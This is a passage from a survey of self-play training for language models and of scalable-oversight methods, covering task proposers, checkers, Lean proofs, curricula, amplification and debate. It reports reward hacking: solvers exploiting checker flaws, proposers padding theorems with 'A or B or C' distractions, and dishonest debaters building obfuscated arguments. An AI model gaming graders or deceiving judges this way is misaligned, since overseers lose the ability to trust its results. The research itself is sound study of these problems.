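Removing either part of the proposer's reward made the gains much smaller. On seven of the benchmarks, the Thinking model gained 2.4 points with the full reward, 0.5 without the part for validity and difficulty, and 0.6 without the part for novelty.

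By step 100, the Instruct run had produced 840 accepted environments. They were more varied than the original ten, but number theory appeared in 68% of them. The run was also too short to show whether EvoEnv eventually declines, as R-Zero did.

### When the program is the question

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids most mismatches between question and code by showing the solver the code. Liu and colleagues later used the system's tasks to measure epiplexity.

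Deduction tasks have computed answers, because Python runs each proposed program to get its output. Abduction tasks ask for an input that produces a given output. They are planted problems, and the grader accepts any input that gives the right output. A badly designed program still makes a fair question, because the task is to work out what the program does, whatever its author intended.

Induction tasks, in which the solver must write the program itself, lack this protection. Because many programs fit any set of examples, the proposer adds a description in words, but nothing checks that description. If the program is described as returning the largest number in a list but actually returns the second largest, the solver can't match both the description and the examples.

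A proposed program also has to run without errors, avoid certain risky packages and give the same output twice. The proposer's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the pass rate is 0 or 1} \\ 1 - \text{pass rate} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proposer gets a reward of 0.9 for a task that the solver passes 10% of the time, and nothing for a task that the solver never passes. The reward is therefore highest for tasks that the solver rarely passes, and with a limited number of attempts, chance often determines whether such a task gets a high reward or none.

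Zhao and colleagues started the loop with a pretrained model and one example, a function that returns its input. They then tested the trained model on three programming and six mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B improved from 56.6 to 61.6 in programming and from 23.9 to 39.1 in mathematics, although it was trained only on code. Its overall average was 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best comparison model, which was trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems.

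Larger models gained more. The overall average rose by 5.7 points for a 3B model, 10.2 for the 7B model and 13.2 for a 14B model. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2.

Random rewards also improved a related Qwen model in Shao and colleagues' experiment, so some of the improvement in mathematics may come from bringing out habits the Qwen models already had. The smaller gain on Llama fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that Llama started out weaker at these tasks.

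Training the proposer accounted for little of the gain. The full method raised the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B model's average score from 39.8 to 46.8, and training only the solver, with no reward for the proposer role, raised it to 45.4. Task variety mattered more, since training on deduction alone gave 43.3.

### Checkers for customer service

Many useful tasks don't consist of predicting what a program does. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to use tools in four simulated settings: calculation, web browsing, retail service and airline booking. The requests in these settings are in ordinary language, and the model has to translate each one into a program that checks whether the request was fulfilled.

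The proposer explores before it writes a task. In the retail setting, it looks up a customer's orders, then writes a request, such as exchanging a water bottle, and a program that checks the database afterwards. Part of the proposer's advantage is that it has already seen the order. Zhou and colleagues remove the order number from the request so that the solver has to find it.

The proposer also supplies an example solution and three wrong solutions. The filter keeps a task only if the checking program accepts the example and rejects all three wrong ones. Very few tasks survive. In the retail setting, the checking program ran for 47.7% of drafts, accepted the example solution for 9.5%, and also rejected all three wrong solutions for 5.2%.

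The wrong solutions were essential. One of the researchers read 50 attempts for each version of the filter and compared the grades with what the solver had done. Testing with an example solution removed many impossible tasks, such as returning an order that didn't exist, but it let through more checkers that were too lenient, including some that passed a solver that had done nothing.

Suppose 5 of 100 draft checkers accept every solution, and only 5 of the other 95 accept the proposer's example solution. Keeping only the checkers that accept the example raises the share that accept everything from 5% to 50%. Running the checkers on any wrong solution would reveal these useless ones, because they would accept it.

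With the full filter, the researcher found no wrongly accepted attempts among the 50. There were still many wrongly failed attempts, mostly because the request left something out. For example, "Help me return one of my latest orders" doesn't say which order, but the checking program looks for a particular one.

Training on 800 of these tasks raised the average success rate from 12.0% to 23.5%. An earlier method reached 12.9%. In that method, the same model wrote tasks without exploring and judged success by reading the attempts. The two methods differ in several ways, so the checking programs may not account for the whole difference.

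This was also a single round of task writing. Much of what the solver learned was specific to each setting, such as how to call a hotel-booking tool correctly. Zhou and colleagues found that training one model on all four settings worked no better than training a separate model for each.

A newer benchmark, *VerifierBench* (2026), directly tests how well agents write checkers. An agent writes a checking program for a task, and the benchmark runs that program on correct and incorrect solutions the agent has never seen. While writing, the agent can test its program only on solutions it makes up itself.

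Self-written tests have the same limitation in training loops. If a model misinterprets "exchange" as "return", it can write a checker, an example solution and three wrong solutions that are all consistent with one another, so the filter would not detect the error.

### Answers that pass for the wrong reason

A solver can learn to exploit a checker's flaw without understanding it. If the solver happens to produce an answer that passes because of the flaw, training makes similar answers more likely.

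If a solver can see the tests in the earlier task about overlapping intervals, it can write a program that returns 5 for the intervals 1–4 and 3–6 without calculating anything. If the grader in the subset-sum task checks only the sum, a solver can pass every time by giving the target number itself as the answer.

Answers that exploit the tests are most dangerous on hard tasks, where real solutions are rare. If a solver finds a real solution in 1% of attempts and exploits the tests in 10%, ten of every eleven passing answers are exploits. The grader gives all passing answers the same score, so most of the reward goes to exploits.

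*Absolute Zero* guards against this in induction tasks by showing the solver only half of the examples and testing its program on the hidden ones too. EvoEnv generates fresh tasks from new seeds, so a memorised answer soon fails. Neither defence helps if the grading rule is wrong, because the answer "21" would still pass in a subset-sum puzzle with a new target.

People make these mistakes too. Zhou and colleagues tested their agents on a benchmark that other researchers had built, and found that 40% of its airline tasks counted an agent as successful if it took no action. They left those tasks out of their experiments.

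### Proofs that no one had found

Proof checkers are the clearest case of a grader that can check work nobody could previously produce. Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Its checker applies the same rules to a homework exercise and to a proof of a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades, and checking a proof doesn't require knowing how to find it.

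On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An internal model produced the results, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents many as new results on open problems. Around 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about using Lean in mathematics.

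OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. A proof checker would have rejected an argument that depended on the wrong sign, however convincing it looked to a reader.

These results are strong evidence against the premise that a model can largely do whatever it can grade. Lean's checker was available before the problems were solved, and it needed no improvement to verify the proofs.

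Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what it should. Suppose a proposer tries to state the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart. It writes: "For every number N, there are primes p and q, both larger than N, that differ by at most 2." This doesn't require p and q to be different, so the solver can choose the same prime twice. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is then enough to prove the statement, and Lean would correctly accept it even though the twin prime conjecture remains unproved.

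A formal proof can also cover less than the manuscript it accompanies. According to a passage of the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, the Lean code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the manuscript's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from partway through the manuscript.

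The checker may also have flaws. The Xena post mentions a past soundness bug in Lean, a flaw that could let a false proof through, and the worry that AI systems trained to satisfy the checker might exploit another. It concludes that AI-written Lean code is important evidence, but that readers should run some tests before relying on it. As of November 12, in many cases nobody had systematically run such tests for the OpenAI release.

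In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support formalising mathematics on a large scale and consider AI remarkably good at both formal and informal proof. But they are deeply concerned by calls to formalise it as fast as possible. They think rushing would be more likely to cause lasting damage than merely to waste resources.

OpenAI's release of AI-generated math papers shows how far grading can extend, but it doesn't show that a model succeeded by training on tasks it set itself. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The published results concern fewer than a tenth of those problems. When every attempt at a problem fails, Lean's verdicts are all zeros, and the solver learns nothing from them. Self-play systems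 for theorem proving therefore also need easier theorems as intermediate steps.

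## Curricula that lead from solved problems to unsolved ones

Foster, Sims and colleagues proved in *LILO* (2025) that most current reinforcement learning methods make no progress on a task that the solver always fails, however good the grader is. A curriculum can get round this by starting with easier tasks that teach part of what the hard one requires.

Suppose a problem has five steps and the solver gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 100,000 attempts. If each step becomes a separate task, a group of eight attempts has a 57% chance of including both successes and failures, so training can start. Once the solver gets each step right 90% of the time, it should solve the whole problem in about 59% of attempts, even if it had never solved the problem before.

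This example assumes that something can identify the five steps and grade each one separately, and that the solver can combine what it has learned. These assumptions nearly hold for arithmetic, where a longer sum is slightly harder, but in competition mathematics someone or something has to invent the intermediate tasks.

### Longer and longer sums

Lee, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained a small model, with 14 million weights, to add. They began with two million correctly answered sums of up to 16 digits, with every number written backwards so that the units came first. The model then answered 50,000 sums with 17 digits. The researchers added its answers to the training data without checking them, trained the model further and moved on to 18 digits. By continuing in this way, they reached nearly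 perfect accuracy at 100 digits. (The abstract gives the starting point as 10 digits, but this experiment started at 16.)

The method works because a model trained on sums of one length can usually do sums one digit longer. Writing the numbers backwards helps, because each digit of the answer then depends only on two digits and the carry from the previous step.

Ordinary addition is harder for a model that writes from left to right, because the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry that starts at the last digit. The model started from 10 digits and got worse after a few rounds. It often left digits out, so Lee and colleagues discarded answers that were much shorter than the longest one in the same batch. With this filter, accuracy stayed above 98% up to 70 digits, and the model could still add 75-digit numbers after 60 rounds.

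The filter can reject some wrong answers by their length, without computing the sum. Two 20-digit numbers always have a sum of 20 or 21 digits, so an 18-digit answer must be wrong. This check misses many errors, but it catches the kind this model tends to make.

Long multiplication needed a stronger filter. Lee and colleagues trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. On 5-digit by 6-digit multiplication, the models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. With both filters, the models went from 5-digit by 5-digit multiplication to nearly perfect results on 9-digit by 9-digit multiplication in 31 rounds.

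Voting works better here than in R-Zero because separately trained models share fewer mistakes than repeated attempts by R-Zero's single model are likely to. Every multiplication problem also has exactly one right answer, so the models' answers can't differ because a question is ambiguous.

However, the model had plenty of outside help. It started with correct answers, and a program wrote all the problems and controlled their difficulty by the number of digits. Lee and colleagues note that difficulty is much harder to define in most real subjects.

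### How errors build up

Going from 10 digits to 100 one digit at a time takes 90 rounds. If each round preserved 99% of the accuracy of the labels, the share left at the end would be

$$0.99^{90} \approx 0.40$$

If each round preserved 99.9%, about 91% would remain. A curriculum with many steps therefore needs very accurate labels at each step, or a way to remove errors before they spread.

Lee and colleagues saw errors spread in this way and called it an error avalanche. Mistakes in one round's answers made the model less accurate at the next length, which put more mistakes into the next round's training data. To test how many errors the model could tolerate, they added wrong answers to the backwards-addition data after round 5 or round 20, then ran five more rounds. The model coped with errors up to a certain level but collapsed above it. It tolerated more errors after round 20 than after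 round 5.

Missing digits and digits that were off by one did more damage than random numbers of the right length, perhaps because random numbers contain no pattern to learn. The model memorised its mistakes and repeated them on the same sums, but often went on to answer longer sums correctly. The 40% estimate is therefore too pessimistic for scattered errors, which the model can treat as exceptions, and may be too optimistic for systematic ones.

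Fewer, larger steps give errors fewer chances to build up. As training went on, the model could handle bigger jumps in length, and a faster schedule took it from 5-digit to 10-digit multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41. But Lee and colleagues chose the size of each jump by measuring accuracy against true answers, which a closed loop doesn't have.

### Puzzles with more people

Logic puzzles also have a simple scale of difficulty, but they were a much harder test of self-grading. In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Bob were telling the truth, Ann would be a knight who had just lied, so Bob must be a knave and Ann a knight. Each extra person doubles the number of possible combinations of knights and knaves, from 8 with three people to 256 with eight.

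Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, had Google's Gemma 3 4B solve these puzzles and grade its own answers. The model judged each answer several times, and the filter dropped answers on which its verdicts were too divided. Training then made accepted answers more likely relative to rejected ones. These are the resulting accuracies:

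| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| Self-graded puzzles with 2–3 people | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% |
| The same, then self-graded puzzles with 4–5 people | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| The same, but with true answers for 4–5 people | 80.8% | 60.9% | 29.8% |

The model doubled its accuracy on the largest puzzles without training on any of them. But when true answers replaced its own grades in the second stage, its accuracy on those puzzles rose by another nine points. Qi and colleagues conclude that the 4B model struggles to grade itself well enough to progress to puzzles with six to eight people. They also found that the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts hardly changed, so self-graded training mostly made the model more reliable on puzzles it could already sometimes solve, as in the pass@k experiments.

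A short program could grade these puzzles perfectly by checking whether each knight's statement is true and each knave's is false, but the model makes mistakes when it grades them, as the smaller Qwen models did with Sudoku. The model also has no simple filter like the one for the length of a sum, because a wrong answer looks much like a right one.

Training on small puzzles before larger ones also helped, giving an average accuracy of 44.8%, compared with 41.1% for mixing them from the start. When true answers were used for grading, the figures were 53.3% and 48.8%. A good order therefore helps with either kind of grading, but it doesn't make up for poor grades, since ordered training without true answers was still less accurate than mixed training with them.

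Gemma 3 12B criticised and revised its own answers, then trained on the cases where it judged that a revision had turned a wrong answer into a right one. It averaged 52.8%, against 53.6% for training on true answers. The same method did not improve the 1B model.

### How large the steps can be

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, prove conditions under which a curriculum should help. They assume that a reliable outside grader picks out the correct answers. In each round, a model with accuracy x answers n questions and trains on its correct answers, of which there are about nx. Leaving out a small correction, they prove that its accuracy after the round is very likely to be at least

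$$1 - \gamma - \frac{A}{\sqrt{nx}}$$

where γ is the share of questions that are unusually hard for the model, and A depends on the range of models that training could produce and on how certain the guarantee has to be.

A more accurate model produces more correct answers to train on, which makes it more accurate still. If γ = 0 and A/√n = 0.2, a model that starts at 10% accuracy is guaranteed 37% after one round, then 67%, 76% and 77%, where the guarantee levels off. A model that starts at 4% has no guarantee, because it produces too few correct answers. With four times as many questions, the guaranteed accuracy is higher than the starting accuracy for any model that starts between about 1% and 89%.

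These are lower bounds, so a real model may do better, but the experiments fit the general pattern. Qwen3-32B improved from 38.6% to 43.8% on GSM8K in three rounds, while a 1B Llama model that started at 3% got slightly worse. Qwen3-32B also lost a point on a set of easy problems where it already scored 97.9%. Qwen3-8B gained three points on GSM8K with 2,400 questions per round but lost four with 600.

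Liu, Dong and colleagues then compare a curriculum that moves up one level of difficulty each round with training on a fixed mixture of all levels. The curriculum has the better guarantee if the model starts out accurate enough, each round has enough questions, and the levels are a moderate distance apart. If the levels are too close together, the order makes little difference. If they are too far apart, the model gets too few correct answers at the next level to learn from. The guarantee is also stronger when the distance between levels is predictable.

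In an experiment on finding shortest paths through networks, the curriculum began to beat the fixed mixture at roughly 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round. The researchers also tested ten types of problem from DeepMind Mathematics, which has easy, medium and hard versions of each. For nine of the ten, the best schedule shifted gradually towards harder problems while keeping some of every level in each round. On problems about finding the nearest whole-number root, a strict progression from easy to hard scored 6.6 points lower than the fixed mixture.

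The theory explains little about the hardest problems. It assumes that every question has a pass rate above zero, but a pass rate of one in a billion is effectively zero when each round has a few thousand questions. It also assumes that the levels of difficulty already exist, but a model that sets its own tasks has to create them.

### A growing stock of theorems

Mathematics has no obvious equivalent of adding one more digit, so a theorem-proving loop needs a proposer to find the next step. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, model theorems as points in a network and link two if any solver would have similar success at proving both. The proposer follows these links from theorems the solver can prove to ones it hasn't yet tried.

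They prove that the number of theorems the solver can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds if, for every finite group of theorems A,

$$\kappa \cdot |\partial A| \ge \deg(A)$$

Here |∂A| is the number of links from the group to theorems outside it, deg(A) is the sum of the link counts of the theorems in the group, and κ is a constant. Under this condition, however many theorems the solver has mastered, a fixed share of their links must lead to new ones. If each theorem leads to two new ones, the frontier doubles every round, but if the theorems form a single line, a run of a thousand mastered theorems still has only two links leading out, so growth is slow.

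The condition is an assumption about mathematics. Even exponential growth could be worthless, because every correct sum is a theorem and a loop could add new theorems forever by making its sums longer. Chen and Li therefore suggest that the proposer should favour theorems from which the solver could reach many different others in a few steps.

This problem has already occurred with STP, a self-play theorem prover (Dong and Ma, 2025) that rewards its proposer for theorems the solver can only just prove. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), STP's theorems tended to cluster around certain topics, even when the proposer started from varied material. Chen and Li report that STP also needed filters to remove inelegant, artificially complicated theorems. A reward based only on pass rate can be the same for a deep theorem and a messy one, because both can be difficult to prove.

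### A proposer, a solver and a guide

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, try to prevent this by giving the proposer a target. In their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, the proposer, the solver and a guide that judges the proposer's work all start as separate copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean proofs. The aim is to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems that the researchers chose in advance.

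In each round, the proposer looks at every target that the solver hasn't yet proved and writes a simpler theorem that might help. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each practice theorem, and Lean checks the proofs. The solver then trains on its correct proofs of theorems that it proved in no more than half of its attempts. The proposer's reward for a practice theorem is

$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

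If the solver's pass rate on the practice theorem is s, then R_solve is 1 − s. It drops to zero if no attempt succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of its batch. The guide gives the theorem points for relevance to the target (0 to 5), complexity (0 to 4) and redundant assumptions (0 or 1), which combine as

$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy}))$$

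A complexity of 3 or 4 automatically makes this score zero.

Suppose the solver proves a practice theorem in two of eight attempts, so R_solve is 0.75. If the guide gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy, R_guide is 6 and the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. If the theorem were just as hard but its conclusion jumbled together unrelated claims, the reward would be zero. Because the formula multiplies the two scores, the proposer can't make up for a useless theorem by making it difficult.

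Without the guide, the proposer learned to write such convoluted theorems. Over 80% of its theorems ended up with conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and its average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets. The solver only has to prove one part of "A or B or C", so the proposer can hack its reward by surrounding an easy claim with distractions that make the theorem look difficult. Training without the guide produced more usable practice theorems than the full method did, but the solver proved fewer targets.

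The damage was smaller than the theorems' appearance might suggest. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to each run and estimated that the model would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with the guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. The version with the guide was ahead throughout the run, though, which is better evidence that the guide helped than the fitted estimates are.

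Giving the proposer a target mattered more. When the researchers removed both the targets and the guide, the proposer wrote theorems on any subject and was scored only on their pass rate. It still wrote plenty of difficult theorems, but the method did no better than plain reinforcement learning on the targets.

The full method's estimated limit was 7% higher than that of plain reinforcement learning. The method also proved nearly 10% of the 1,346 targets that plain reinforcement learning never proved. This second comparison favours the full method, because the researchers selected targets that plain reinforcement learning had failed to prove, and the self-play run was about twice as long. Even so, the solver learned to prove theorems that had given plain reinforcement learning no signal over millions of attempts.

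After 200 rounds, the 7B model had proved more of the targets than a 671B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts at each. The 7B model's total counts every target it proved at any point in training, over about 1,600 attempts at each. The result shows how much practice can improve a small model's performance on a fixed set of problems, but it doesn't show that the 7B model is the better prover in general.

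The training loop depended on outside input. People supplied the target theorems, and Lean graded every proof. The researchers also wrote the guide's scoring rules after studying the flaws in an earlier run, and trained the guide on 2,048 examples from an OpenAI model so that it would answer in the right format. The model contributed the intermediate problems that led from theorems it could prove to ones it couldn't.

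### Leaving the proposer untrained

A proposer that never trains can't learn to exploit its reward. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, uses one for hard problems. A fixed Gemini model writes variants of each problem, and AlphaProof trains on them while still working on the original.

Bailey and colleagues tried a frozen proposer in their own system. It beat plain reinforcement learning but did worse than a trained proposer, even one without a guide. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the frozen proposer tended to write, so it had less and less useful practice. This may matter less for AlphaProof, which can concentrate on a single problem.

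The solver's training can also keep the proposer from finding theorems of intermediate difficulty, which it can do only if the solver keeps trying different approaches. When Bailey and colleagues switched to a common training algorithm similar to GRPO, the solver's attempts at each theorem became nearly identical. It then proved most theorems either every time or never, so the proposer earned almost no reward and stopped learning. Self-play did no better than that algorithm alone.

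### Paying the proposer for progress

Another option is to reward the proposer for the results of training on its tasks. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) do this with a system called SOAR. They took competition problems that Llama-3.2-3B had failed in all 128 attempts and set half of them aside for testing. The proposer never saw any of the problems.

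In each step, the proposer writes several batches of 64 practice questions with answers. A copy of the solver trains briefly on each batch, then attempts a sample of the hard problems. The proposer's reward is the change in accuracy:

$$R = \text{accuracy after practice} - \text{accuracy before practice}$$

When the average reward is high enough, the improved solver replaces the old one, and the proposer has to find questions that help the new solver.

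The researchers then trained fresh solvers on the best practice questions together with the hard problems. These solvers reached a pass@32 of about 19% on unseen hard problems from MATH, compared with 9.6% for solvers trained only on the hard problems. On HARP, another set of competition problems, the improvement was 4.2 points. Making four times as many attempts at each hard MATH problem during training, without practice questions, added only 2.8 points. The 9.6% result also shows that some of the hard problems had low but nonzero pass rates.

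The practice questions gave about three-quarters of the benefit of adding 6,750 human-written MATH problems. Training the proposer didn't make it better at solving the hard problems, which supports the idea that setting useful exercises and solving the hard problems are separate skills.

Sundaram and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check the practice questions, and it found that 63% were well posed but only 32.8% had fully correct answers. This seems to conflict with R-Zero, where invalid questions held the solver back. One likely reason the errors did less harm in SOAR is that it used no more than a few hundred practice questions, and real problems with correct answers corrected the solver afterwards. The reward also screens out harmful batches, because a batch that teaches the solver something false will tend to lower its accuracy on the hard problems.

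For comparison, the researchers trained three other proposers to write questions of moderate difficulty, as R-Zero does. More of their answers were correct (55%), but their questions were less useful and much less varied. By one measure, 128 of these questions contained about 11 distinct ideas, compared with 28 for SOAR's best questions. Solvers that practised on one of the three proposers' questions made little or no progress on the hard problems.

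### Which reward survives long training

Pass rate alone is not enough to guide a curriculum from solved problems to unsolved ones. R-Zero's proposer ended up writing ambiguous questions, and Bailey and colleagues' proposer wrote tangled theorems, because each could earn a reward for any kind of difficulty. Using pass rate alone can still work for a while, and some runs stop before the questions or theorems get noticeably worse.

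Practice theorems that are relevant to a target and checked for quality have the best record over long runs. Bailey and colleagues' solver was still improving after 200 rounds, and its practice theorems stayed about as short and simple as the targets. After about a million attempts in the same tests, their method overtook STP, which starts from theorems the solver has already proved. But a frozen guide's criteria for a good exercise don't change, and Bailey and colleagues doubt that these criteria will be enough for the hardest problems.

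Measured progress should be the most difficult reward to exploit, since a useless question earns nothing however hard it is. But it has been tested much less. Sundaram and colleagues tried it on one 3B model for at most 200 proposer updates, and each reward required training several copies of the solver. It also gives no signal until practice helps the solver get at least one more hard problem right, a gain of 1.6 points on each sample of 64. A guide, by contrast, can score an exercise even when the solver is still far from solving the target problem.

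Bailey and colleagues suggest combining the two rewards by training the guide on the solver's history, so that it learns to give high scores to the kinds of practice theorem that soon led to a proof of the target. Its scores would then improve without a separate training run to test every batch.

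## Decomposition and debate as ways to judge work beyond the judge

A program can grade a subset-sum puzzle and Lean can grade a proof, but neither can grade a plan for a clinical trial. A judge may still be able to grade the plan if the task is broken into parts the judge can handle. Suppose the plan is to test a blood-pressure drug on 40 patients. A judge with little medical knowledge can't say whether the plan is good, but can check the objection that 40 patients are too few by putting the plan's figures into a standard formula.

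Decomposition and debate are forms of what researchers call scalable oversight, methods that let a judge supervise work it couldn't evaluate unaided. Decomposition splits the judging into parts, and debate has two models argue about where the work goes wrong.

### A judge with many copies of the model

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification, which pairs a person with many copies of a model, X. To begin with, X answers at random. Training then repeats four steps:

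1. The person breaks a question into subquestions.
2. Copies of X answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines these into an answer to the original question.
4. Training adjusts X to give that final answer straight away, without subquestions.

In the first rounds, X learns only what the person can answer alone. With X's help, the person can then answer slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer next. The person and the copies of X together stay slightly more capable than X, and X keeps learning from them. The question can also be about the quality of a piece of work, such as a transit system design, with subquestions about its costs, likely passengers and risks.

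One of the five test tasks was to work out where an item ends up when a fixed shuffle of 64 items is repeated a given number of times. The team could look up where a single shuffle sends an item. Once X can answer for 16 shuffles, the team can answer for 32 by asking X where the item is after 16, then where an item in that position goes after 16 more. X then learns to answer for 32 in one step.

The method solved all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than training on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 example decompositions per task, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written program replaced the person, so the experiments don't show that people can break up real tasks usefully.

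Iterated amplification assumes that a person coordinating several copies of a model does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues point out that ten copies working together need only do 10% better than one for the model to have something to learn.

It also assumes that errors don't pile up. If X is right 99% of the time and the next level needs two of its answers, the team is right about 98% of the time. If X copies the team exactly, six such levels reduce its accuracy to

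$$0.99^{64} \approx 0.53$$

In the experiments, accuracy fell only slightly from one level to the next. But the tasks had exact answers, and the program split and combined them without error.

### Help with grading only

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) describes recursive reward modelling, which uses a model's help only for grading. At each step, the previous step's model helps a person evaluate a new model's work. The person's verdicts train a reward model to predict how the person would score other work, and reinforcement learning trains the new model on those predicted scores.

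Their example is a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading and assessing each draft would take a person far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and people can train the assistants on them separately.

In the 2018 version of amplification, the team has to produce a good answer for X to copy. In recursive reward modelling, the team only has to tell better work from worse, so the new model can write a novel that nobody on the team could have written. This works only where evaluating work is easier than producing it, and only if the assistants' tasks are simpler and narrower than the new model's.

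The decomposition must also cover everything that matters. If the assistants check a trial's statistics, budget and safety rules, but nobody checks whether patients would agree to take part, training does not reward the solver for writing a plan they would join. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions. They leave open whether an assistant's small mistakes would grow over successive steps or whether the process could correct them.

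### Finding one wrong number in 1,024

Debate relies on an opponent to find omissions. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version in which two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which model wins. One model's gain is the other's loss, so each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers. Alice says 51,207 and Bob says 51,200. The judge has the list but no time to add it up.

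Alice has to give separate sums for the first 512 numbers and the last 512, and the judge checks that they add up to 51,207. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two sums is wrong. Bob has added up both halves himself and disputes the first. Alice then splits that half into two groups of 256, Bob disputes one of them, and so on. After ten halvings, they are arguing about a single number. Alice says the 389th number is 57, the judge looks it up and finds 50, and Bob wins.

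The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number instead of doing 1,023 additions. For a million numbers, 20 halvings would be enough. If Alice's total had been right, she could have told the truth at every step, and Bob's challenges would have ended at a number that matched the list.

### What optimal debaters can prove

Irving and colleagues describe the power of debate using complexity theory, which classes problems by the time or memory they require. Let the judge be a program H whose running time is polynomial in the question's length. Alice can win a debate on question q if

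$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\ H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has an answer (x₂), and so on until the judge decides for her. If such a judge only checks one proposed solution, it can handle problems in NP, such as Sudoku. With optimal debaters and a polynomial number of statements, it can decide every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

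The judge also has to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a calculation made of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. With s gates, the judge needs to read at most about log₂(s) + 3 bits. For a million gates that is 23 bits, 20 to identify the gate and three for its output and two inputs.

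The theorem assumes that the debaters have already found their optimal strategies, and most of the difficulty lies in finding them. Bob could dispute the right half of the list only because he had added it up himself, and for some PSPACE problems the equivalent work would take longer than any computer could manage. The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and base their hopes for real debates on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

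In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study whether debaters could learn good strategies from a judge's verdicts. They find problems on which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

Each error by the judge can also cause many errors by the learner. For any constant d above 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge errs k times. With d = 20, 50 bad verdicts could cause roughly 1,000 wrong answers. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, 50 errors in that feedback would add little more than 50 mistakes over a long run.

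### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano describe trying debate with human debaters and judges. They found a problem that better rules did not fix, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build an argument that both sides know is wrong, but neither can find the mistake.

Alice and Bob are debating whether a very large number is prime. It is actually the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that it isn't prime without finding its factors, and nobody has published a fast way to find them. Alice claims that the number is prime because it has no factors below some value M and none above it. Bob knows from the test that she is wrong, but he can't tell which of her two statements to dispute without finding a factor. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he chose in two and he has to guess again.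 The debate almost always ends at a number that isn't a factor, so Alice wins.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust it. They worried more about physics questions, because they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying. To a judge, a debate over such an argument would look much the same as an honest debate in which every step anyone checks is correct and the other side insists there is an error somewhere.

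They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would probably expose its flaws. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one false step ruins it. Ten random checks have a 1% chance of finding that step. If it takes at least 200 false steps to ruin the argument, ten random checks of a ruined argument have at least an 89% chance of finding a false step.

### Doubly-efficient debate

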